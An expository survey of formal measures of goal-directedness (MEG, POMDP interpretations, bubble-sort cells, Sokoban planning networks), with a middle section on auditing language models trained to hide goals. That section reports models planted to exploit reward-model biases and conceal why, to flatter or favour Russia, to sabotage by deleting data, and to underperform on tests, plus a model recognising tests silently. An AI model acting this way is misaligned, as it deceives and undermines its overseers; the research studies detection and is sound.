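*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) treats a machine as goal-directed if it can be interpreted as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, an agent must choose actions to earn the most reward over time without seeing the full situation. A machine counts as solving one if its states can be interpreted as consistent beliefs and its output is always the best action given those beliefs.

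One example comes from a problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number that stands for the probability that a hidden variable is 1 rather than 2. In state 0, the machine takes an action that, according to the model, makes both values equally likely. The input it then receives has a probability of 0.2 if the variable is 1 and 0.6 if it is 2. Bayes' rule gives the value 1 a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, and the machine's own formula also moves its state from 0 to 0.25.

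McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, dropped the internal states and used only outward behaviour. They read a system as trying to make some event happen at least once, in a world that may exist only in the interpretation. They show that every system has such a reading, though it may be trivial. For example, if nothing the system does affects the event, every action is equally good. (The full mathematics is in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).)

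A goal-and-belief interpretation can fully determine a system's behaviour only if the system is deterministic. If a random mixture of two actions is optimal, then always taking either one is optimal too, so the goal cannot explain why the system mixes them. Every system has at least one goal-and-belief interpretation, so checking whether one exists is a poor test of goal-directedness.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

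*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how much a goal helps to predict a system's choices. Calculating it requires a list of the system's decisions, the information available at each, the effects of each option and a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is. The search-efficiency score of Chis-Ciure and Levin instead measures how efficiently a system reaches the goal.

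The calculation compares the system with imaginary agents that pursue the same utility with different degrees of competence. Among all the ways of earning a given average utility, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random one, so that the model assumes nothing except the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, such an agent chooses option *d* in situation *s* with a probability proportional to

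exp(*β* × expected utility of *d* in *s*)

At *β* = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as *β* grows it takes the best option more and more reliably. A negative *β* favours the worst option. Where there are several decisions in a row, the expected utility includes the effects of later choices. The score is the advantage of the best of these agents over random guessing:

MEG = max over *β* of the average of Σ [ln P*β*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*k*)]

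Here *k* is the number of options at each decision, the sum runs over the decisions, and the average is over the system's actual behaviour. A program can find the best *β* by trial, raising it when the system gets more utility than the model and lowering it when the system gets less.

Take one choice between two options, of which the system picks the useful one with probability *p*. Suppose the model picks it with probability *r*. The model's average log-probability is

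*p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*)

This is highest when *r* = *p*, where it equals −*H*(*p*), the negative of the entropy of the system's choice. Random guessing gives −ln 2. The score is therefore

MEG = ln 2 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

If the useful option is worth +1 and the other −1, the results are:

| Chance of picking the useful option | Best *β* | Score |
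|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | −1.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 1 | +∞ | 0.69 |

The score measures evidence. If a system picks the useful option in nine choices out of ten, that record is about 40 times as probable under a model with *p* = 0.9 as under coin-tossing. This ratio is roughly *e*^(10 × 0.37), where 0.37 is the score.

As the table shows, a system that always picks the worse option scores as high as one that always picks the better option. MacDermott and colleagues justify this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but they mention that one could instead give worse-than-random systems a negative score. Doubling every utility, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the score. The score is zero if the system can't affect the utility. Its highest possible value is the sum of ln *k*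 over the decisions, so totals for systems with different numbers of decisions are not directly comparable.

If the utility function is unknown, the program can search a class of candidate functions and report the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both this method and the version for a known utility function on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. Both scores fell when they made more of the agent's moves random. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell, because the goal was easier to reach and reaching it was therefore weaker evidence of goal-directedness. The highest score across the candidate goals stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as it would if those were the only goals. The utility function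 that best predicts a system's behaviour can therefore reward fewer outcomes than the one the system was built to pursue.

They also prove that if a system affects an outcome only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. This helps detection, because a distant goal should leave evidence in what the system does sooner. But it also means MEG alone can't show whether the step is a means or an end. Kenton and colleagues' method can, by cutting the link between the step and the outcome.

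### Four answers about one sorting cell

In cell-view bubble sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if the neighbour is larger, and otherwise stays where it is. If a cell always follows this rule, and its left neighbour is larger ten times and smaller ten times, it swaps ten times and stays ten times.

The method of Orseau and colleagues gives an answer that depends heavily on the device models. Let the agent model aim for order, with a mistake rate that could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The chance of 20 correct decisions is then 1/21. Three reasonable-looking sets of devices give these results:

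| Device models | Probability of the 20 decisions | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A separate chance of swapping in each of the two situations | 1/121 | 0.85 |
| The correct rule, with one mistake rate | 1/21 | 0.50 |
| The four possible rules, without mistakes | 1/4 | 0.16 |

The cell is a borderline case, like the thermostat. Its rule and its goal predict the same decisions and take about as many words to state, so whether it counts as goal-directed depends on assumptions about mistakes.

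The cell clearly fails Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would not change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone changes the program so that a request to swap leaves the two cells where they are, and a decision to stay makes them change places. The cell would still ask to swap with larger neighbours, which would now preserve every error it met. A programmer who knew about the change would have written the opposite rule, so the cell and its programmer together pass the test.

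The cell counts as goal-directed under Biehl and Virgo's test if its state records the result of its latest comparison. The two states then represent the beliefs "out of order" and "in order" about the pair. Each comparison updates the belief correctly, and swapping only when the state represents "out of order" is the best way to produce order.

MEG gives the highest possible score, 0.69 per decision, if the utility is whether the pair is in order immediately afterwards. Reversing the effects of the cell's decisions would leave the score at 0.69, because the cell would then reliably choose the worse option. A frozen cell that never swaps scores 0, since staying is correct only half the time.

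The disagreement between MEG and Kenton and colleagues comes from different meanings of "goal". A cell that restores order after someone scrambles the row has a goal in the minimal sense, as does a thermostat. Adapting to a reversal of cause and effect is a much stronger requirement, which many animals would meet only after learning, so failing that test is not evidence that a system lacks a goal in the minimal sense.

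MEG can also differ greatly between two cells that both help to sort the row. A cell that follows insertion sort waits until everything to its left is in order. Suppose that half of its left neighbours are larger and that it can swap with only a fifth of those. It then makes the choice that leaves the pair in order 60% of the time, and scores 0.02. Insertion sort still sorts the row, so the low score means only that the immediate order of the pair poorly predicts what this cell does next. If the utility were the order of the whole row at the end of the run, waiting would lower the score much less.

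### Many goals for one behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why behaviour alone cannot identify a goal. They split behaviour into a reward function, which states what the system values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all its mistakes and biases. Anyone who observes only the actions has to infer both. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The bubble-sort cell, for instance, fits all of these descriptions:

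| What the cell values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Order | takes the best option |
| Disorder | takes the worst option |
| Nothing | follows its fixed rule regardless |
| Swapping with larger left neighbours and staying beside smaller ones | takes the best option |

All four readings predict the same swaps, so more observations cannot distinguish them. Biehl and Virgo's method allows another reading, because the interpretation includes the cell's model of the world, which may be false. The cell could be interpreted as valuing disorder and choosing sensibly, but always being wrong about what a swap does.

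Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest description does not help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the description. Every description that reproduces the behaviour contains enough information to specify it, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour. The descriptions in the last two rows of the table are very close to this minimum, because they restate the behaviour and add almost nothing. The second row is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses both the values and the planner. The paper is mainly about human goals, and it argues that the description of a human most people would call reasonable is likely to be more complicated than those in the last two rows.

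Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds when both the values and the planner are unknown. It is weaker if the investigator fixes the planner in advance, as MEG does by allowing only agents whose competence varies with *β*. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, one that nobody can derive from the observations. But because *β* can be negative, MEG without the optional sign still does not distinguish a cell that pursues order from one that pursues disorder badly.

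The class of utility functions matters as much as the planner. A cell that faces two situations and has two options can follow four deterministic rules. If the utility may depend on the situation and the option in any way at all, every one of the four rules gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what that rule does. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, in general, every deterministic system has maximal goal-directedness with respect to its own actions. They avoid this by measuring utility over other variables. If utility depends only on whether the pair ends in order, and half the pairs start out of order, the scores do differ:

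| Rule | Score with unrestricted utility | Score with utility for order |
|---|---|---|
| Swap only with larger left neighbours | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Swap only with smaller left neighbours | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always swap | 0.69 | 0 |
| Never swap | 0.69 | 0 |

### The eye of the beholder

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It argues that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

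Some of their arguments concern situations where choices make no difference. If a mouse is looking for cheese on a grid that contains none, or if a black hole will swallow it whichever way it goes, searching and wandering at random are equally good. They say that such a mouse would count as directed at any outcome it cannot influence, because every behaviour is optimal. This is a weak objection to MEG, which gives the mouse a score of zero. MacDermott and colleagues describe a low score as a lack of evidence, so a system with a low score may still have a strong goal.

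Their argument about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, any food or relief from hunger, and the same behaviour can fit all of these goals. The sorting cell has the same problem, since it may aim to put one pair in order or the whole row. In bubble sort, every swap that corrects a pair also removes exactly one inversion from the row, so the two goals never conflict in ordinary runs. An experimenter could create a conflict by making each swap at one end of the row scramble several cells at the other. The cell would continue to swap, so the local goal would predict its behaviour better. Experiments can resolve some of these ambiguities, but a finer distinction always remains untested.

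Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that watch each other while looking for the same cheese. The best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This difficulty arises for animals and AI systems that interact, but it is much smaller for sorting cells, whose fixed rules don't involve predicting other cells.

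They argue that looking inside the system does not solve the problem, because many different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. But their failure doesn't show that the weights lacked this information. The weights fully determine what each network does, and running a network on examples from both tasks might well have revealed which one it had learned.

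### Where the agent ends

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) treats a fall in entropy as a complete criterion for goal-directedness. When a system can start in many states but end in only a few, its entropy falls, and we can no longer tell from its final state where it started. Wherever this happens, an observer can name the final states as a goal. Because the basic laws of physics are reversible, the information about the starting state can't vanish, so it must have moved outside whatever the observer calls the agent.

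In Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment in physics, a gas fills two chambers joined by a small door. A demon opens the door only for molecules moving from right to left, until all the gas is on the left. If the description leaves out the demon, the gas behaves as if it had the goal of shrinking. But the demon's memory records where the molecules came from. If the system includes the demon and its memory, entropy stays constant and the apparent goal disappears.

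A sorting program works the same way. A row of 100 different numbers can start in any of 100! orders (about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷) and always ends in the same one, so sorting it loses about 525 bits of information. But if the program keeps a list of every swap, anyone can run the sort backwards and recover the original row. By Samengo's definition, the row alone approaches a goal but the row and the list together do not, even though the numbers move in the same way in both cases.

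The other measures are equally sensitive to where the system's boundary is drawn. For example, Kenton and colleagues' method reclassifies a thermostat from a device to an agent when its designers are included. They also report that what counts as a decision or a goal in their diagrams depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the real goal is left out, the method labels whatever leads directly to it as the goal.

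### A relative measure can still be wrong

The measures are not arbitrary, because an investigator who has stated the boundary, the variables, the candidate goals and the permitted kinds of mistake has made a prediction that may turn out wrong. In Samengo's example, if the demon takes weekends off, the claim that the gas wants to shrink becomes less accurate, and an observer needs a model that distinguishes weekends from working days to predict well. Samengo adds that people who see intention behind everything predict badly. Similarly, the description "it puts each pair in order as soon as it can" predicts every decision of a bubble-sort cell but, in the earlier example, only 60% of an insertion-sort cell's. Two observers who use the same definitions will agree on both figures.

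Rajcic and Søgaard accept these measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they fit. MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that a score holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one initial choice differs and leads them into different surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the surroundings, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish goals that keep predicting behaviour from those that matched it only by coincidence.

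Stating the candidate goals in advance also guards against chance matches, which become likely when an investigator tries many possibilities, as in the search for memory in gene networks. Investigators can also check whether the best-matching goal predicts new choices. If a system chooses between two options by tossing a coin, even a goal that matched its first ten choices perfectly should predict only about five of the next ten.

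## Checking detection methods on AI models with known hidden goals

Sorting rows and Lenia creatures have no known goals to check a detection method against, which was a problem when the formal measures disagreed about one sorting cell. With AI models, researchers can deliberately train in a hidden goal. They then ask people or programs that don't know the goal to find it, and score the detection method by the share of planted goals found. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

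### One planted goal and four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known test of this kind. The goal they planted concerned reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. A chatbot can earn high scores by exploiting any odd preferences a reward model has.

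*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of the model's training. First, the model learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide its reasons for doing so.

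Marks and colleagues found that the model also acted on biases among the remaining five, which it had only seen described in text and had never been rewarded for following. This helped to show that it had acquired the goal of pleasing reward models and not just 47 habits, since habits alone would not explain why it acted on the other biases.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Those three had the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. The successful teams searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often name. They also got the model to write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to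 conceal the goal had less effect. The result suggests that this access helps, but only one team lacked it, so skill or luck could also explain the difference.

### AI agents as auditors

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the task to an AI agent. It found the goal in only 13% of attempts and tended to stick to an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

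Sparse autoencoders helped these agents only when the autoencoder's training text included the invented Oxford documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been an indirect way to search the training data. A goal that arose by accident would probably have no document describing it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a natural language autoencoder. One AI model describes the target's internal activity in words, and another tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. The training text was general and did not include the Oxford documents, but the autoencoder started from a copy of the target, which had already learned from those documents.

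*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that agents with this tool found the goal 12 to 15% of the time without seeing any training data, four to five times the baselines' rate. This rate isn't comparable with the earlier 13% because the auditing agent was different. The tool mainly helped agents connect a bias they had already seen, such as the chocolate bias, with the idea of exploiting reward models. It did little to help them find more of the individual biases.

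Agents that could search only the first-stage data did better than agents that could search the data from every stage. The agents with full access mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to have started, and missed the Oxford documents.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

One planted goal is too few to compare detection methods. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. Before this second round of training, models confessed in about 9% of tests if they had learned from conversations and 51% if they had learned from documents. The more effective method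 cut both rates to 2% or less.

An AI agent questions each model and submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. These are some of the average success rates:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
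| Chat, plus a helper that writes the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |

The best method leads because of its results on the models that learned from documents, where it succeeded on 86.6% of attempts in one group and 82.6% in the other. The four groups are the same size, so its average on the models that learned from conversations must be about 31%. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

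Tools that read a model's internal activity did worse than the best helpers. Sometimes the agent failed to use the right clue when a tool produced it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, for instance, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, likewise finds no clear gains for auditing agents from current tools of this kind.

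Agents using the adapter from *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had the highest overall success rate, at 59%. The adapter is a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned, and it was trained using hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. The next-best method in the paper's comparison scored 53%, but the adapter's lead over the 58.0% in the table is only about one point. The adapter is also unreliable. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that its success rate ranged from nearly perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the model had learned it.

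On a copy of the model from the four-team game, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two when the model answered without it. But it never revealed the goal of pleasing reward models. An auditor could find many biases this way and still miss the goal behind them.

Most of the behaviours planted in AuditBench's models are habits. One model, for example, becomes increasingly cheerful as a conversation goes on, which is not obviously a goal. The behaviour closest to a goal in the minimal sense is steering users towards emotional attachment. An auditor could test this by repeatedly changing the subject and checking whether the model steers the conversation back.

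### Wrong guesses and false alarms

An agent counts as successful even if it makes one correct guess and nine wrong ones, so the 59% success rate is not the share of guesses that were right. In a real audit, someone would have to work out which guess to believe. A useful null model would be an agent that submits ten guesses without contacting the target. This agent would probably score above zero, because flattery is an obvious guess.

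All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often a method would wrongly flag a harmless model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless models that had no such training. A human auditor working with an AI agent classified all five correctly within two hours; the chance of getting all five right by coin toss is 1 in 32.

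Without the human, the agent's overall report and average scores identified only one saboteur. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations from the other two, but this evidence got lost in a summary of about 2,100 conversations. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, so the result is only weak evidence about detecting concealed goals.

The auditors had a much harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025). One team trained models to do badly on tests on purpose, and another had to identify those models without accusing honest ones. Ten detection methods failed to do this reliably. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter later reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from these models, but also in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that weren't underperforming.

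### How planting affects the score

Models with planted goals can test a detection method only if the planting worked. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 models showed their planted behaviour more often than the original model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter standard to 13 AuditBench models. The behaviour had to appear in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than in an ordinary model. Only seven passed. The study's own detection method worked on all of them, but they were the models in which the behaviour was easiest to produce.

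How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily a tool can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method. Even so, tools that read internal activity found the quirks much more easily in some models than in others, and no training method consistently made them easiest to find. Quirks were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

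Planting a behaviour in a model can also have side effects that make it a poor stand-in for a real one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether the model has kept its general abilities, as well as whether the planted behaviour appears. By its count, most earlier studies, including the one by Marks and colleagues, reported only whether the behaviour appeared.

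The more basic limit is that people choose what to plant. They must be able to describe a behaviour to produce training examples and to judge whether a guess is right. A goal that arises by accident may have no short description, and its traces may be spread more widely through the network. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Failure on planted goals is therefore more informative than success, because there is little reason to trust a method with other goals if it misses the kinds people have already thought of.

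### Plans that nobody planted

Researchers have also found goal-related structure in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, although nobody built it in. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The networks learned from rewards alone, and their code contains neither a planner nor a model of how the game works. They solve more levels when made to wait before moving, which looks like planning but could also come from complicated rules of thumb.

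Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside the network, whose three layers each hold 32 numbers for every square of the board. They trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from those numbers. One probe predicted whether a box would later be pushed off a square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the player's route. Similar probes given only the board did far worse, so the original probes were not just calculating the moves from the board position. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

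A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plan. For each direction, a probe has a pattern of 32 numbers that it treats as a sign of that direction. Adding the pattern to a square's numbers should make the network plan to go that way. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then marked the short route as unused and the start of the long one as the way to go. These are the shares of levels that the network solved by the long route:

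| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe's pattern | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's pattern | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns are the null model. They often pushed the network off the short route too, so any disturbance can sometimes do this, but the probes' patterns worked much better.

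*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar network on difficult levels. A probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the box plan changed the next move as intended in 49.3% of cases. Editing the player's planned direction worked in only 7.1%, although a probe could read that direction fairly well. With probes alone, both kinds of information would have looked like part of the plan.

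Behaviour alone can show that the network gets boxes to targets from many starting positions. The probes also show that the network contains a route before it makes the moves, and the edits show that the moves depend on that route. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. This recovery is better evidence of a goal in the minimal sense than the plan itself, because the plan is only a means.

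Researchers disagree about whether the network searches, meaning it compares several plans and picks the best. Bush and colleagues saw signs of a search that works forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network scores competing plans, though they had low confidence in this conclusion. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced part of the mechanism and showed that the network does extend plans from both ends. When a route fails, the network erases the last few steps so that another can take their place.

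The network also sometimes walks in circles before it makes a push it can't undo. Nobody specified this behaviour, and each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. But its plan changes 60% faster while it circles, so the walking seems to give it time to plan. Four extra steps lose 0.4 points and finishing a level earns 10, so circling raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than about four percentage points. Circling therefore serves the task, although it looks like one of Levin's side quests.

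### Is language a distraction?

Levin has suggested that the text language models produce may distract people from what else the models do, much as the sorted numbers could distract from the clustering. There is good evidence for a weak version of this claim, that a model's text leaves out important things that happen inside it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. These signs appeared in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 sets of tests. In seven of those 10 sets, the model's text never mentioned a test. Making the tests more realistic reduced the signs or left them unchanged. The researchers also edited a description of a planned rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", and converted the difference back into internal activity. This changed the model's rhyme about half the time.

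A stronger claim is that language models have goals unrelated to anything their text is about. Verbal descriptions are a poor way to test this. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Levin argues that physicists see only mechanisms because they use voltmeters and rulers. By the same reasoning, a tool that produces sentences can detect only what sentences can express. The autoencoder's descriptions also contain invented details, and they capture only 60 to 80% of the variation in the model's internal activity. The remaining variation could be noise or something nobody has named.

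Audits have found some behaviour that nobody planted. Bricken and colleagues' agents found that Claude Opus 4 tends to drift towards spiritual themes in long conversations with another copy of itself, which Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor. To show that this is an attractor, researchers would have to start conversations on many subjects, interrupt the drift and see whether it resumed. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. Both behaviours were visible in the text, so neither shows that audits can find unplanted behaviour that the text doesn't reveal.

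A direct test would need a variable that doesn't depend on what the text means, such as the rhythm of long and short sentences. Researchers would disturb the rhythm, for example by inserting a run of very short sentences, and measure whether and how quickly the AI model returned to it. The null model could be a simple program that imitates the sentence lengths in the training text. If this program returned to the rhythm just as quickly, a goal wouldn't be needed to explain the AI model's behaviour.

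## Knowing which unobserved behaviours to look for

A researcher could measure countless things in a language model, such as sentence rhythm, and even tiny systems have more properties than anyone could check. A yes-or-no property divides a system's possible states into those that have it and those that don't. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide the four permitted label orders of the four-cell row. A row of 20 cells that are each on or off has about a million states, and the number of ways to divide them has more than 300,000 digits. This count leaves out properties that involve change over time, such as clustering that rises and then falls.

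Most of these properties are arbitrary lists of states, and someone has to pick the few worth testing. Powers had to guess which variable a person was controlling, Beer had to decide what counted as a surviving glider, and every curiosity search needed a behavioural descriptor. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they looked at only one emergent behaviour in their sorting rows, clustering by algotype. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion with David Spivak 1*, Levin says clustering was the first thing he thought of, and guesses that the cells are doing 900 other things nobody has looked for.

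### A handbook of animal behaviour

Levin suggests starting with behaviours that psychologists already know how to test for. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that his group is writing suites of code to screen systems for unexpected properties, guided by a "behaviorist handbook". Behaviourists study what an animal does without making claims about its inner life, so their tests don't depend on what the subject is made of.

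Abramson and Levin (2021), in *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, set out part of such a handbook for newly built organisms, such as swimming clusters of frog cells. They list six types of learning:

| Type | What the experimenter does | Sign of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | repeats one stimulus | the response weakens |
| Sensitisation | repeats one stimulus | the response strengthens |
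| Alpha conditioning | pairs a weak stimulus with a strong one | the weak one triggers a strong response |
| Classical conditioning | pairs a neutral stimulus with one that triggers a response | the neutral one triggers the response |
| Instrumental conditioning | rewards or punishes something the subject already does, such as moving down a runway | the subject does it more, less or faster |
| Operant conditioning | rewards an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever | the subject does it at a different rate |

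They advise testing a new system for all six, starting with the simplest. Early trials can omit controls while the experimenter looks for suitable stimuli, but formal experiments need them. For classical conditioning, the crucial control group receives the same two stimuli separately. The experimenter halves the time between trials for this group so that the neutral stimulus appears about as often as in the paired group.

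A handbook also limits how freely researchers can interpret what they see. David Spivak, the mathematician in the podcast conversation, worries that people find what they are looking for. He gives the example of the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who reports finding quantum mechanics in systems of simple rules, and asks how anyone else could tell whether it is there. Levin replies that conditioning has a standard procedure, so researchers can't invent a definition to suit the result. This helps, but they can still choose which parts of the system count as the stimulus and the response.

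The handbook is limited to what psychologists have noticed in animals, and Levin concedes that there is no guarantee it is complete. For instance, the colliding particles that compare block sizes in the density automata match none of the six types of learning.

Instrumental and operant conditioning are the tests most relevant to goals, but they are also the hardest to apply to an unfamiliar system. Habituation, sensitisation, and alpha and classical conditioning require only stimuli that produce a response, whereas instrumental and operant conditioning require a consequence that matters to the subject. To find one, Abramson and Levin suggest watching what an organism seeks out, or starting with something unpleasant such as an electric shock. Nobody knows what would serve as food or a shock for a gene network. An experimenter who did know would already have found a state that the network seeks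 or avoids, which is most of what the test was meant to reveal.

The test itself can also cause a negative result. Abramson and Levin describe crabs that did badly at pressing a lever when experimenters held them in clamps but pressed it readily in a small box. Stingless bees learned nothing in a conditioning experiment when confined in tubes but learned quickly in small bottles.

Zhang and colleagues call for "broad, unbiased analyses" that would find behaviour people tend to overlook. A program can at least test variables that nobody has thought of individually. For example, when a person in Powers's experiment kept bars 1 and 4 level, a program could have calculated which weighted sum of the four positions varied least. It would have found the difference between the positions of bars 1 and 4 without anyone suggesting it. But that calculation could miss someone keeping the bars in a particular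 order from top to bottom, because order is not a weighted sum. Someone still has to choose the class of variables, and a larger class produces more chance findings.

### False hits from many tests

A test at the 5% level gives a positive result 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Testing 900 properties would produce about 45 false positives.

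The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false hit at or below 5%, but makes real effects harder to detect. In this table, the real effect is three standard errors in size, meaning three times the typical chance error in measuring it:

| Properties tested | Chance of a false hit without correction | Corrected threshold for each test | Chance of detecting the real effect after correction |
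|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 85% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% | 49% |
| 900 | almost 100% | 0.0056% | 15% |

For a first screening, it often makes more sense to accept some false hits and then remove them with new runs. Suppose that 10 of the 900 properties are real effects of this size. The first round, at the uncorrected 5% level, would find eight or nine of them along with about 45 false hits. Retesting only these hits would leave about seven real effects and two false hits, and a third round would probably remove the remaining false hits. The new runs need new starting states, because a deterministic system started from the same states will produce the same false hits.

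Zhang and colleagues don't mention correcting for multiple tests, but their clustering result would still be significant after a correction. The smallest gap between a mixed row and its control was 0.04. If the mixed rows varied about as much from run to run as the controls did, this gap is about seven standard errors, and even a correction for 900 tests requires only about four.

Simulations are easy to repeat, so chance is easier to rule out than ordinary explanations, such as some cells being faster than others. Extra runs don't remove those explanations, and they can make trivial differences look important. With a million runs for each condition, a clustering gap of 0.0002 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. With that many runs, the size of an effect and whether a null model also produces it matter more than its statistical significance.

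### Deciding what counts before looking

Researchers can also produce false hits without running extra tests if they decide what counts as a result after seeing the data. They can avoid this by writing down the property, the expected direction, the null model and the threshold before the runs begin.

A study by Samanta and colleagues shows why it matters to know which behaviours to look for. They counted how often the recovery time of their simulated populations jumped after a given number of pulses. Jumps generally became rarer with more pulses, roughly following an exponential curve, but three points between the fourth and seventh pulses looked too high. After inspecting the graph, they left out those three points and refitted the curve. The share of the variation it explained rose from 95.2% to 98.1%, which they took as confirmation that the three points were a genuine anomaly.

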